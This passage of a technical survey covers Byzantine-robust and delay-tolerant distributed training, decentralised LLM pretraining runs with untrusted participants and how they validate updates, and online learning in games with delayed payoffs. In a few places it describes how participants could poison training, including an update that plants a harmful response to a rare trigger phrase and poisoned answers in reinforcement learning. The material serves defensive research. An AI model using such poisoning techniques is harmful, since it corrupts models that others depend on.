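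The share of attackers in these tests was about a hundred times what the example above allows, so the proof doesn't explain the success. DeMoA did poorly with some other robust rules. It also beat the standard momentum method when there were no attackers, so part of its advantage comes from handling absence better rather than from resisting attacks. Otsuka and colleagues leave attacks aimed at the stored momentum to future work. For example, a Byzantine client could send a harmful message just before a long absence and let the server keep using it.

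The same idea would work without a server. An agent that stores the last message from each neighbour still has seven honest values and three false ones after a round with heavy losses. But a jammer who blocks the same neighbours for long enough can make their stored values useless.

### Altered messages between honest agents

If neighbours share a secret key, the receiver can detect and reject a message that a man in the middle has changed, so the message is lost instead of corrupted. *RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) studies networks without this protection, where the attacker can also move from link to link. A Byzantine agent is a special case of this attack, in which the attacker alters every message from one agent in every round.

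An attacker can defeat defences that rely on a sender's history by moving between links. If it alters a different one of an agent's five incoming links in each round, every neighbour looks suspicious after five rounds, and an agent that bans suspects would have banned all of them. A trimmed mean avoids this problem because it is computed separately in each round, and it needs only a limit on the number of altered messages that reach an agent in a single round.

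RESIST uses this kind of screening in $J-1$ rounds of communication before each gradient step. In each round, the agents exchange models and combine them with a robust rule. With $J=2$ and a trimmed mean, the update is the same as BRIDGE's with a fixed step size.

The extra averaging rounds bring honest models closer together before the next gradients push them apart. In the line of three agents with a step size of 0.1, A and C settle about 1.38 away from the best shared model if they average once per gradient step, and about 0.75 away if they average three times. More rounds also give the attacker more chances to alter messages. But a false value that survives trimming must lie within the range of the honest ones, and this range shrinks as the agents approach agreement, so the attacker can distort the average less in later rounds than in the first.

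For losses with a minimum curvature, Fang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step until it reaches a limit that depends on the heterogeneity and the attack. If all agents have the same loss function, the limit is zero. They also prove guarantees for some losses without this curvature, though these are weaker for general non-convex losses. In their experiments, a larger $J$ could speed up convergence for the same amount of communication, with fewer gradient computations. This is most useful when computing gradients takes more resources than sending messages.

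### Dropping suspected links on purpose

Agents can also drop links on purpose to defend against attackers. GT-PD, by Dezhboro and colleagues, drops links at random, with a higher probability for suspicious neighbours. It builds on gradient tracking, in which each agent keeps a second variable $y_i$, called its tracker. In every round, the agent averages its neighbours' trackers with its own and adds the change in its own gradient. If averaging preserves the mean, the mean of the trackers always equals the mean of the agents' latest gradients. Agents can then follow the network's overall gradient and, without noise, reach the best shared model exactly, even with different data and a constant step size.

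One round of GT-PD works as follows:

1. Each agent sends its model and its tracker to its neighbours.
2. For every link, the two agents compute a trust score from the models and trackers of the previous round, and the score determines the probability of keeping the link.
3. They decide whether to keep it with a shared random seed, so that two honest agents always make the same choice. If they drop it, each returns the weight to its own values.
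4. On the links it keeps, each agent clips incoming models to within a distance $\tau$ of its own model, and incoming trackers to within $\tau$ of its own tracker.
5. It averages, takes a step against its tracker and updates the tracker with its new gradient.

The trust score, for which a high value means low trust, is

$$S_{ij}=\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{\frac12\big(\|x_i\|^2+\|x_j\|^2\big)+\epsilon_x^2}+\frac{\|y_i-y_j\|^2}{\frac12\big(\|y_i\|^2+\|y_j\|^2\big)+\epsilon_y^2}$$

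where $\epsilon_x$ and $\epsilon_y$ are constants that prevent division by zero. Each part lies between 0 and 4. If the score is at most a tolerance $S_0$, the agents always keep the link. Above that, they keep it with probability $e^{-\gamma(S_{ij}-S_0)}$, where $\gamma$ sets how strict the test is. Adding the two parts prevents an attacker from sending an honest tracker to excuse a false model, at least if the false model scores high enough.

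Extreme values don't get the highest scores. Ignoring small constants, if an agent's model is 6, an honest neighbour at 5 adds 0.03 to the score and an attacker at −6 adds 4, but an attacker at 100 adds only 1.76 and one at a million adds no more than about 2. With the paper's experimental tolerance of 3, the agent would always keep its link to an attacker at 100 whose tracker looked honest, and clipping would then have to limit the damage.

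Dropping a link and clipping both preserve the honest mean when only honest agents are involved. Dropping preserves it because both agents on the link take back the same weight. Clipping preserves it provided all agents use the same radius, because the corrections on each link are then equal and opposite. For example, if two agents at 6 and 0 give each other a weight of one third and clip at 1.5, the first moves down by 0.5 and the second moves up by 0.5. A trimmed mean generally lacks this symmetry because one agent may discard its neighbour's value while the neighbour keeps the agent's.

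### Full and partial isolation

Dezhboro and colleagues use the term "complete isolation" for the case where agents never keep a link to an attacker, so the attackers have no influence. They prove that GT-PD then converges to a noise floor which, for small step sizes, matches that of training with a server. But their trust score can't achieve complete isolation, because it never exceeds 8 and so the probability of keeping a link never reaches zero. Complete isolation would require the agents to know who the attackers are.

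Under partial isolation, each false tracker shifts the mean of the honest trackers, and later averaging preserves the shift because it preserves the mean. Clipping limits each contribution but not the total. If each honest agent has one Byzantine neighbour with a weight of one fifth, and the clipping radius is 1.5, the attackers can add up to 0.3 to the error of the mean in every round, or 30 in a hundred rounds.

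A variant called GT-PD-L therefore makes the trackers forget. It multiplies the averaged tracker and the old gradient by $1-\beta$ in every round, and the accumulated error can't exceed

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}\tau$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest total weight that an honest agent gives to Byzantine neighbours. With $\beta=0.1$, this is 2.7 in the example. The agents also forget part of what they learned from honest neighbours, so gradient tracking no longer fully corrects for their different data.

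Dezhboro and colleagues tested both versions on handwritten digits with 20 agents, four of them Byzantine. Each agent had four neighbours, and the honest agents had different data. The last two columns give the average probability of keeping a link.

| Attack | Trimmed mean | GT-PD | GT-PD-L | Links between honest agents | Links to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed models | 82.6% | 86.5% | 86.9% | 0.13 | 0.026 |
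| Small shifts within the honest spread | 84.0% | 5.9% | 88.3% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Messages that oppose the true gradient | 84.6% | 84.2% | 86.7% | Not stated | Below 0.004 |

GT-PD-L beat the trimmed mean by 4.3 percentage points under both reversed models and small shifts. Dropping failed to isolate the attackers who used small shifts, because they stayed so close to the honest agents that their links survived more often than honest ones. Dropping at these rates raises the attacker's share of received messages from 25 to about 34 per cent for an agent with three honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour. Against reversed models, it lowers that share to about 6 per cent. Dezhboro and colleagues credit clipping and forgetting for the result under small shifts. A run of GT-PD-L without dropping would show whether dropping helped under any of the three attacks.

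The reported probabilities also don't match the stated settings. With $S_0=3$ and $\gamma=1$, no link's probability can be lower than about 0.0067, but one reported average is below 0.004. A tolerance of 0 would fit better. Noise tends to make trackers point in unrelated directions, which gives a score of about 2. With a tolerance of 0, that score gives a probability of 0.135, close to the 0.13 in the table. If the experiments ran without the tolerance, honest agents lost many more messages than the method is designed to drop.

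### Sending only part of the model

In partial sharing, a client deliberately sends only a few entries of its model in each round. Lari (2025), in *Distributed Learning with Enhanced Efficiency, Robustness and Privacy*, studied one such method, PSO-Fed, when some clients send falsified models. It resisted these attacks better than other methods designed to save communication, without extra computation for the clients. Under attack, PSO-Fed also has a best step size, so making the steps ever smaller doesn't keep reducing the error.

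Partial sharing protects against the attack possibly because clients keep learning between exchanges. Suppose an attack adds random errors to an entry each time clients share it, while each client uses its own data to correct every entry in every round. If clients share an entry in only a fifth of rounds, the attack adds errors a fifth as often but the correction is as strong as before, so the variance caused by the attack falls to a fifth. If an entry improved only in rounds when clients shared it, errors and corrections would become less frequent by the same factor, and partial sharing would give no protection.

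PSO-Fed differs from other communication-saving methods in more than the number of entries sent, so comparing them doesn't measure the interaction effect. If each client picks its own entries, attackers can all choose the same entry, as in the earlier example of sparse messages.

### What lost links cost in sparse networks

Robust training without a server is sensitive to the spectral gap, which every dropped link tends to reduce. In *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks*, Li, Cao and Song compare methods by their transient, the number of rounds needed before training speeds up in proportion to the number of agents. For existing Byzantine-robust methods based on decentralised gradient descent, the bound on the transient grows with the inverse sixth power of the gap. Their method, BRED, reduces this to the inverse square when the share of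 attackers $\delta$ is small. Adding momentum (BRED-M) reduces the part of the bound due to attackers from $\delta^2$ times the inverse sixth power to $\delta^2$ times the inverse fourth.

Symmetric message loss multiplies the spectral gap of the average mixing matrix by the share of links that survive. Substituting this smaller gap into these bounds shows roughly how much effect the lost messages have.

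| Share of links that survive | Inverse square | Inverse fourth power | Inverse sixth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 times longer | 4 times longer | 8.5 times longer |
| 50% | 4 times longer | 16 times longer | 64 times longer |
| 13% | 59 times longer | 3,500 times longer | 207,000 times longer |

The last row corresponds to the share of honest links that GT-PD-L kept under the attack with reversed models. GT-PD-L still learned well within 30 passes through the data, so the sixth power probably overstates the effect of lost links in many real networks. It also comes from bounds for other methods. The bounds are enormous for sparse networks even when no links are lost. On the ring of 100 agents from the first section, the inverse sixth power of the gap is about $2\times10^{17}$ and the inverse square is about 580,000.

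## Training large models over the internet with untrusted participants

Organisations that train language models over ordinary internet links face slow connections, machines that drop out, rounding and gradient noise together, and some also let strangers contribute computers. Most build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), in which participants train alone for many steps before exchanging their model changes. Their reports give detailed figures on speed and model quality but few on attacks.

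### Many local steps, then one exchange

One round of DiLoCo, as Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe it, runs as follows:

1. All participants start with the same model.
2. Each takes $H$ training steps on its own data.
3. Each subtracts its new model from the old one. This difference is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The participants average their pseudo-gradients.
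5. Each applies the average to the old model, using momentum, so that all hold the same model again.

*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) tried this with 500 local steps on a model with 1.1 billion parameters and four workers. Local steps make slow links tolerable because participants communicate less often. They also average out gradient noise. While the model moves only a little, the noise in a pseudo-gradient grows like $\sqrt H$ and its component in the true direction grows like $H$, so 30 local steps reduce the noise relative to that component by a factor of about 5.5. Attackers then have less noise in which to hide a false update, but one that gets through replaces 30 steps of work instead of one.

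Local steps also let participants' models drift apart between exchanges. Suppose one participant has the loss $\frac12x^2$ and another has $\frac32(x-4)^2$. Their average loss is lowest at $x=3$. If each trains to its own optimum, they report 0 and 4, and averaging these puts the shared model at 2. Organisers can limit this drift by giving everyone similar data.

### Runs with vetted participants

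Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was trained on machines from 30 providers on three continents, with up to 14 machines running at once, each with eight graphics processors. The machines trained locally for about 38 minutes before each exchange, which typically took 103 seconds within the United States and 469 seconds worldwide. Training continued when machines left one by one, but when 4 of 12 disappeared at once, the team restarted from a saved checkpoint.

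All the machines shared a private network, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe no check for false updates. Their averaging method would make such a check difficult. The machines form a ring, and each adds its values to a partial sum and passes it on, so no machine sees another's separate update. A dishonest machine could also alter the combined values of all the machines before it. The 8-bit format doesn't limit how large an attacker's values can be, because its range adapts to the values in each message.

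Nous Research trained a 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience, on its Psyche network. The company claims in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run verified that models of this size can be trained over internet bandwidth. Participants exchanged compressed updates at every step. The company's *Democratizing AI* reports that sending only signs and positions, without magnitudes, made messages more than three times smaller. According to LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, some participants act as witnesses and verify received results with Bloom filters, which are compact records of a set of items. A Bloom filter can help confirm that a result arrived, but not that the sender computed it honestly.

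Google's researchers have also adapted DiLoCo to unreliable hardware (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). A method that tolerates failing machines may still not protect against a machine that keeps running and sends false values.

### Runs open to strangers

Anyone with an internet connection could help train Templar-1B, a 1.2-billion-parameter model. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) call this the first truly permissionless run of its kind. The run lasted 20,000 rounds, and participants earned cryptocurrency tokens according to the measured value of their updates.

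*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 72 billion parameters and at least 70 participants, each expected to have eight or more data-centre processors. Each participant divides the model's weight matrices into blocks of 4,096 entries and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a participant sends 0.22 bits per parameter, about 146 times less than with 32-bit numbers. INTELLECT-1 sent 11 times as many bits per parameter for each local step.

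The reported speed doesn't fit these sizes. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange among 20 participants takes 70 seconds, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. At that limit, a participant would need about ten minutes to download the other 19 participants' messages, which are about 2 gigabytes each. Downloading them in 70 seconds requires more than 4 gigabits per second, so the limit may have applied separately to each of a participant's eight processors.

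The finished model scored about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, considers it good by the standards of 2023 or 2024 but old-fashioned for 2026. The claim that its training run was the largest of its kind is disputed, because 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025.

Pluralis went further in accepting ordinary hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pluralis-8B was trained on 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer graphics processors, which joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. Each machine holds only one of the model's seven stages, and every batch of data passes through one machine per stage. No machine has to hold the whole model, but this adds traffic between stages, which Pluralis compresses about a hundredfold.

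Splitting the model also lets a Byzantine machine affect more batches. If a tenth of the machines in every stage were Byzantine and batches were spread evenly, 52 per cent of batches would pass through at least one of them. Pluralis routes more work to faster machines, so an attacker with fast hardware would handle a larger share.

In tests on a smaller model, training suffered only when fewer than about 85 per cent of machines took part in averaging, and it recovered once the system removed the failing ones. An attacker who controlled more than 15 per cent could therefore try to slow training by staying out of the averaging.

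| Run | Participants | Exchange | Content of a message | Late or missing participants | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters | Vetted, up to 14 at once | Every 100 steps | 8 bits per parameter | Removed after 6 seconds without a signal | None described |
| Consilience, 40 billion | Vetted | Every step | Signs and positions | Join or leave between groups of steps | Witnesses |
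| Templar-1B, 1.2 billion | Open, best 15 per round | Every round | Largest entries after a transform | Late uploads ignored | Loss-based score |
| Covenant-72B, 72 billion | Open, up to 20 per round | Every 30 steps | 0.22 bits per parameter | Reserves take their place | Loss-based score, equalised lengths |
| Pluralis-8B, 8.6 billion | Open, 330 machines in all | Infrequent, in the background | A small share of the parameters | Work routed around them | Software verified on joining |

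### Scoring each update

Templar-1B and Covenant-72B both use a scoring system called Gauntlet. A validator downloads a participant's pseudo-gradient $\Delta$, applies it to the current model $\theta$ on a trial basis and measures how much the loss $L$ falls on a small sample of data:

$$\text{LossScore}=L(\theta)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta)$$

where $\beta$ is a small step size. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance from a target of 6, the model is 4 and $\beta$ is 0.5. An honest gradient of −2 moves the model to 5 and scores 1.5. The reversed gradient moves it to 3 and scores −2.5.

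The scores vary widely from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank the participants it tests in the same round. It then updates their long-term ratings from these rankings. The validator also assigns each participant its own data. A participant's update should reduce the loss more on that data than on other data. If a participant's updates repeatedly fail to do this, it may have copied someone else's work.

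This approach depends on compression, which makes messages small enough for every participant to download all the selected updates separately, instead of passing partial sums around a ring, and for the validator to test them one at a time. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, the paper on Covenant-72B's compression method, confirms that rewards in this system depend only on the compressed updates.

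Gauntlet can still miss attacks. In Templar-1B, the validator measured the loss for only five participants per round. With 25 participants, an attacker would have an 11 per cent chance of avoiding that test for ten consecutive rounds. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may go undetected and that a single bad update can arrive before the participant loses its rating. An attacker could, for example, send an update that lowers the loss on ordinary text but makes the model respond harmfully to a rare phrase that the validator's sample is unlikely to contain.

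To limit the damage from one bad update, Templar-1B gives all updates the same length before averaging them, and Covenant-72B scales them relative to the median length. This protection weakens when honest updates point in less similar directions. Suppose there are 16 honest updates and one false one, all of length 1. Each honest update has a component of 0.5 in the useful direction, and their other components cancel out. The honest updates then contribute 8 in total, and the attacker can cancel 1, or an eighth of the progress. If compression reduces the useful component to 0.25, the honest updates contribute only 4, and the attacker can still cancel 1, which is now a quarter.

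Gauntlet also relies on the validator's honesty. In Templar-1B, the validator with the most tokens staked chose whose updates counted, which gave it much of a central server's power. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI later left Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosted its run, alleging that a co-founder of the network was trying to regain control over the project.

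### How an honest update fails the check

An honest update that arrives after the deadline has no effect on the model. Missing the deadline also lowers the participant's score by a quarter each time the validator checks. Five such penalties would leave 24 per cent of the score if nothing raised it in between.

A participant may also meet the deadline but compute its update on an old model. Templar-1B checks for this by comparing a few of the participant's parameters with the validator's. In that run, every update moves each parameter up or down by the same amount $\alpha$, so the average difference divided by $\alpha$ roughly equals the number of missed updates. The validator penalises a participant if this ratio exceeds 3.

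The count can understate how far behind a participant is, because upward and downward moves cancel. If the directions were random, a participant three updates behind would score only 1.5 on average, and one 14 updates behind would still pass. The loss test is more sensitive. In a simulation, Lidin and colleagues had an honest participant pause for three rounds and then continue from its outdated model. Its rating soon fell below that of a participant that had kept up.

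Compression can make an update stale even when it arrives on time. Covenant-72B's participants use error feedback and shrink their saved changes by 5 per cent per round, so half of an unsent change remains after 13 rounds, or about four and a half hours. In the example with a target of 6, suppose a participant saved a gradient of −2 when the model was at 4 and sends it after others have moved the model to 6. The validator's trial step then moves the model to 7, and the honest update scores −0.5.

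Sparse messages may also make the check for copying less reliable. If the 64 largest changes in a block are much the same for everyone's data, they are weak evidence of which data a participant used.

An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round of Covenant-72B's training, and the run used updates from 16.9 of them. Updates from the other 7.5 could have included copied, poor and surplus ones, but the Covenant-72B report doesn't break them down, so the share of honest work that the check rejected is unknown.

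An earlier version of Gauntlet let the participants' models diverge, as asynchronous training does. Lidin and colleagues could then no longer tell whether a low score came from a poor update or from a difference between the participant's model and the validator's. They therefore returned to keeping all models synchronised, which makes scoring easier but disadvantages slow participants.

### Recomputing gradients instead of scoring them

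An earlier research design needs no trusted validator. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, have participants check one another's calculations exactly:

1. Each participant computes a gradient on data that a public random number determines, and broadcasts a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the gradient does.
2. Each participant collects one slice of everyone's gradient, combines the slices with a clipping rule and returns the result.
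3. The participants jointly draw random numbers to choose validators and the participants they will check.
4. Each validator recomputes one gradient and compares hashes. If it reports an error, everyone repeats the calculation and bans whichever side was wrong.

The researchers trained an image classifier with 16 participants, 7 of them Byzantine. With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough against every attack except small shifts that stayed within the spread of honest gradients, which required two. The participants usually banned all attackers within 150 steps. If validators and targets are chosen uniformly at random and attackers send false gradients at every step, banning all seven should take about 37 steps on average. Training a language model also recovered after attacks by 7 of 16 participants.

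Exact checks leave less room for small deviations than Gauntlet's scores do, but they can also reject honest participants, because different processors may round the same calculation differently and so produce a different hash. With DiLoCo, a validator would have to repeat all the local steps, and rounding differences could grow with each one. For Covenant-72B, repeating them would take about 20 minutes on the same hardware. Gauntlet allows participants to use different settings or more data than the standard script.

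Late messages are a greater danger. A participant can have another removed for missing a deadline, but must leave as well. Gorbunov and colleagues reason that every pair removed this way contains at least one Byzantine participant. That reasoning fails if a bad connection between two honest participants makes one miss the other's deadline. In a group of 16 with 7 attackers, removing one honest pair leaves 7 honest participants and 7 attackers, so the honest participants lose the majority that the proof requires.

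One attacker can also register under many names. Gorbunov and colleagues require newcomers to compute correct gradients for some time before their work counts, which ties an attacker's influence to its computing power. Gauntlet squares participants' scores before dividing the rewards, so one strong participant earns more than several weak ones with the same total score.

### Checking generated text

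In reinforcement learning, participants can contribute a model's written answers instead of gradients. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a run by Prime Intellect in which some machines generate answers, validators check them, and other machines train on those that pass. The generating machines keep working while new model weights are being sent to them, which reduces idle time, but some answers may come from an older model.

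The validators use locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar inputs similar hashes. In principle, this allows for small rounding differences that would make an exact hash comparison fail. But a looser match also lets an attacker change more without being detected.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) reports attacks on this kind of training in experiments on mathematics and programming tasks. Malicious participants shared poisoned answers, and some attacks reached a 100 per cent success rate within 50 training rounds. Two defences, one based on the probabilities the model assigns to an answer and the other using a second language model as judge, stopped every attack except one that caused delay with correct but needlessly long answers.

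### The missing comparison

No organisation appears to have published runs that compare the same attack with and without a friction such as delay or rounding. INTELLECT-1 had both of these frictions but no deliberate attackers. The open runs may have had attackers, but nobody knows how many, and there was no matching run without them. Avraham and colleagues varied participation and hardware speed, which are frictions rather than attacks.

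Gorbunov and colleagues come closest, because they compare training with and without attackers. In one attack, Byzantine participants send honest gradients that are 1,000 steps old. This shows how well the method withstands delay used as an attack, but not whether delay among honest participants makes another attack worse.

A small version of one of these runs could answer this question by using the four-way comparison from the first section, with dense and compressed messages and a fixed set of attackers. If the scoring system stayed the same throughout, the comparison would also show how often it rejects honest updates only because they were compressed.

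## Learning in games with delayed, lost, rounded or noisy payoffs

In a repeated game, delay, loss, rounding and noise distort each player's estimate of what its actions would have earned. The harm depends on the opponent. In self-play, the other players change their strategies slowly, but an opponent who ignores the algorithm can change strategy abruptly at any time, and late payoffs then do more harm.

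### Predicting the next payoff

In matching pennies, the first player wins if the coins match. Let $x$ be the first player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and $y$ the same for the second player. The first player earns $xy$ on average. It would earn $y$ by always playing heads and $-y$ by always playing tails. At the equilibrium, both players choose heads and tails with equal probability, so $x=y=0$.

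In ordinary learning, each player takes a small step towards the action that has just paid better:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta\,x_t$$

These strategies never settle, because the first player moves towards the second player's more frequent side while the second player moves away, so the two circle the equilibrium. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, their distance from it grows by about 0.5 per cent per round until the strategies reach the limits of −1 and 1. With suitably small steps, the average strategies still approach the equilibrium, because deviations in opposite directions cancel out.

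In optimistic learning, each player assumes that its next payoffs will equal its last ones and responds to them in advance. Once the real payoffs arrive, it takes the prediction back. The first player's rule becomes

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,y_t+\eta\,(y_t-y_{t-1})$$

and the second player's changes in the same way. The distance from equilibrium now shrinks by about 0.5 per cent per round.

A general bound explains why this works in other games too. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, use it in the form

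$$\text{Reg}_i\le\alpha+\beta\sum_t\|u_i^t-u_i^{t-1}\|^2-\gamma\sum_t\|x_i^t-x_i^{t-1}\|^2$$

where $x_i^t$ is player $i$'s strategy in round $t$ and $u_i^t$ lists what each of its actions would have earned. The second term is the cost of wrong predictions, and the third is a credit for the player's own movement. A player's payoffs change only when the others change their strategies, so across all players the credits can cover the costs. With a small enough step size, total regret stays below a constant however long the game lasts, which explains the $1/T$ rate for zero-sum games mentioned in the first section. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, use the same link between one player's movement and the others' payoffs.

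### How one late payoff spoils the prediction

Suppose the second player's strategy $y$ falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and will next be 0.1. Without delay, the first player has seen both 0.3 and 0.2. It counts the 0.2 a second time as its prediction for the next round, and this prediction is wrong by 0.1. If payoffs arrive one round late, the first player has seen only the 0.3. Counting the 0.3 a second time fills in for the missing 0.2 but leaves no prediction for the next round, so the player is in effect using ordinary learning.

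Fujimoto and colleagues confirmed this by solving the equations for matching pennies. If payoffs are $d$ rounds late and each player counts the latest one $n$ extra times, then for small steps each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about

$$e^{(d-n+1/2)\,\eta^2}$$

| Delay in rounds | Extra copies of the latest payoff | Change in distance per round, step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.5% |
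| 0 | 1 | −0.5% |
| 1 | 1 | +0.5% |
| 1 | 2 | −0.5% |

With one extra copy and any delay, the exponent is positive for every step size, whereas in the earlier examples of gradient training, a small enough step always offset the delay.

Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that a delay of a single round raises the total regret of standard optimistic learning in matching pennies from a constant to at least the order of $\sqrt T$, which is no better than ordinary learning. Their proof lets strategies take any value, not just those between −1 and 1, but they saw the same behaviour in experiments with valid probabilities.

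### More weight, or more copies

The table also suggests a remedy, which is to count the latest payoff $d+1$ extra times. Of these copies, $d$ stand in for the missing payoffs and one predicts the next round. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this makes total regret constant again in general games, but at a price that grows with the square of the delay. One old payoff now represents $d+1$ later rounds, which lie 1, 2 and so on up to $d+1$ rounds after it. These gaps add up to

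$$\lambda=\frac{(d+1)(d+2)}{2}$$

With a delay of 10 rounds, $\lambda$ is 66, so the proof requires steps 66 times smaller than without delay, and its bound on total regret is 66 times larger. The bound on a single player's regret still grows as $T^{1/4}$, where $T$ is the length of the game.

In simulations of matching pennies with a delay of 10, regret settled at a low level with weights of 11, 13 and 15, but stayed large and oscillated with weights from 1 to 9. With a delay of 30, regret was still of order $\sqrt T$ even though the weight of 35 exceeded the delay, because a step size of 0.01 was too large for such old payoffs. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with a delay of 4, the strategies moved away from equilibrium with weights of 3 and 4, and converged to it with weights of 5 and 6, faster with 6.

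Predicting further ahead than the next round can therefore help. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2026) studied this in *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction*, for two-player zero-sum games in which strategies can take any value. With a weight of $d+1$, their bound on the number of rounds needed to halve the distance from equilibrium grows like $(d+1)^5$. With a weight of $\frac32d+1$, it grows like $(d+1)^2$ times a logarithm, partly because the players can take larger steps. For a delay of $d=10$, these factors are about 161,000 and 530, ignoring constants.

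Each player can also avoid old predictions by running $d+1$ copies of the undelayed algorithm and using them in turn. With a delay of 10, the first copy plays rounds 1, 12, 23 and so on. The payoff from round 1 arrives at the end of round 11, before this copy plays again, so each copy runs as if there were no delay. If each copy has constant regret, their combined regret is of order $d+1$. *Optimal Learning in Games under Delayed Feedback* (Zhuang, Tsuchiya and Ito, 2026) proves this bound up to logarithmic factors, both for the sum of the players' regrets and for each player's own regret.

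They also proved that for any way of learning, there is a game in which every player's regret is at least of order $d+1$. We would expect some loss of this size, since no player sees any payoff during the first $d+1$ rounds. The copies' dependence on delay is therefore nearly the best possible, but both players must know $d$ and follow the same schedule.

### Tying each strategy to several earlier ones

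Real delays vary, and players rarely know them in advance. Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays*, developed an algorithm for this case, Multi-Anchor Optimistic Online Mirror Descent (MAO-OMD). After each round, a player does the following:

1. It collects all payoffs that have just arrived, whichever rounds they belong to.
2. From each of them, it subtracts the prediction it used in that payoff's round.
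3. It takes the oldest payoff that has not yet served as a prediction and uses it to predict the next round. If there is none, it predicts zero.
4. It chooses the strategy that does best against the sum of these values while staying close to several of its earlier strategies, which are called anchors.

In symbols, if $g_s$ is the gradient of the player's loss in round $s$ and $h_s$ the prediction it used for that gradient, the next strategy is

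$$w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\Big\{\Big\langle h_{t+1}+\sum_{s\in N_t}(g_s-h_s),\,w\Big\rangle+\sum_{s=0}^{t}c_s\,D(w,w_s)\Big\}$$

where $N_t$ contains the rounds whose gradients have just arrived, $D$ measures the distance between strategies, and the weight $c_s$ determines how strongly the player holds on to its strategy from round $s$. The starting strategy is $w_0$.

Suppose the payoff from round 1 arrives two rounds late and all others arrive on time.

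| Round | Payoffs available before it | Round that supplies the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | None | None |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 to 5 | 4 |

One late payoff makes every prediction from round 5 onwards two rounds old instead of one, even if later payoffs arrive on time. In exchange, each payoff is used as a prediction only once, which is necessary for the proof. If both players receive their payoffs at the same times, their predictions come from the same past round, and the prediction errors depend only on how much the players' strategies have changed since that round.

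The anchors limit the penalty from these errors. Before round 4, the player receives the payoffs from rounds 1 and 3 and can correct its prediction for round 1, but the correction is less effective the further its strategy has moved since then. In the proof, the penalty is the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the old and new strategies. Ordinary optimistic learning limits only the distance from the previous strategy, here that of round 3. MAO-OMD also anchors the new strategy to that of round 1, which limits the penalty.

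Too many anchors would stop the player from learning, so Esposito and colleagues limit the total weight that later strategies can place on each earlier one. This total can't exceed the weight used to compute the earlier strategy. With this limit, most of the terms that the anchors add to the regret bound cancel. The algorithm adds new weight only through the starting strategy, as prediction errors build up. It reserves part of each strategy's weight until that strategy's payoff arrives, and it reserves less when many other payoffs are outstanding.

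If both players use MAO-OMD, each has regret of order $\sigma_{\max}+1$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest number of payoffs outstanding at once. $\sigma_{\max}$ can be far smaller than the longest delay. If one payoff is 1,000 rounds late and all others arrive on time, $\sigma_{\max}$ is 1. With a method designed for a fixed delay, the players would have to prepare for a 1,000-round delay in every round.

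### Why delay costs more against a hostile opponent

The same algorithm also protects a player whose opponent does something else. If $d_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of all delays, its regret against any opponent is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T+d_{\text{tot}}}$$

which is the best possible order. For 10,000 rounds with a fixed delay of 10, $d_{\text{tot}}$ is about 100,000. Before constants, the bounds are as follows.

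| Opponent | No delay | Delay of 10 rounds | Added by delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses MAO-OMD too | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Does anything | 100 | 332 | 232 |

Delay therefore adds about 220 more to the regret bound against a hostile opponent than to the self-play bound, a positive interaction when measured as a difference. Measured as a ratio, the interaction is negative, because delay multiplies the self-play bound by 11 and the hostile-opponent bound by only 3.3. The constants in the proofs also reduce the ratio between the two bounds. In matching pennies with delay, they raise the self-play bound from 11 to about 390 and the hostile-opponent bound from 332 to about 1,400.

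In self-play, old payoffs remain useful because both players slow down as they approach equilibrium. A hostile opponent can keep making old payoffs useless. Suppose it tosses a fair coin every 11 rounds and plays the result for the whole block. The first payoff from each block arrives after the block has ended, too late for the player to respond. The 10,000 rounds then amount to about 909 rounds with stakes 11 times as large, so the regret is on the order of $11\sqrt{909}$, again about 332.

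In matching pennies, whatever the player did, it would break even on average against this opponent. But the opponent will have shown one side of the coin more often, and always playing that side would have earned about 265 on average. The player's expected regret is therefore about 265, so the large bound against a hostile opponent is not just a weakness of the proof.

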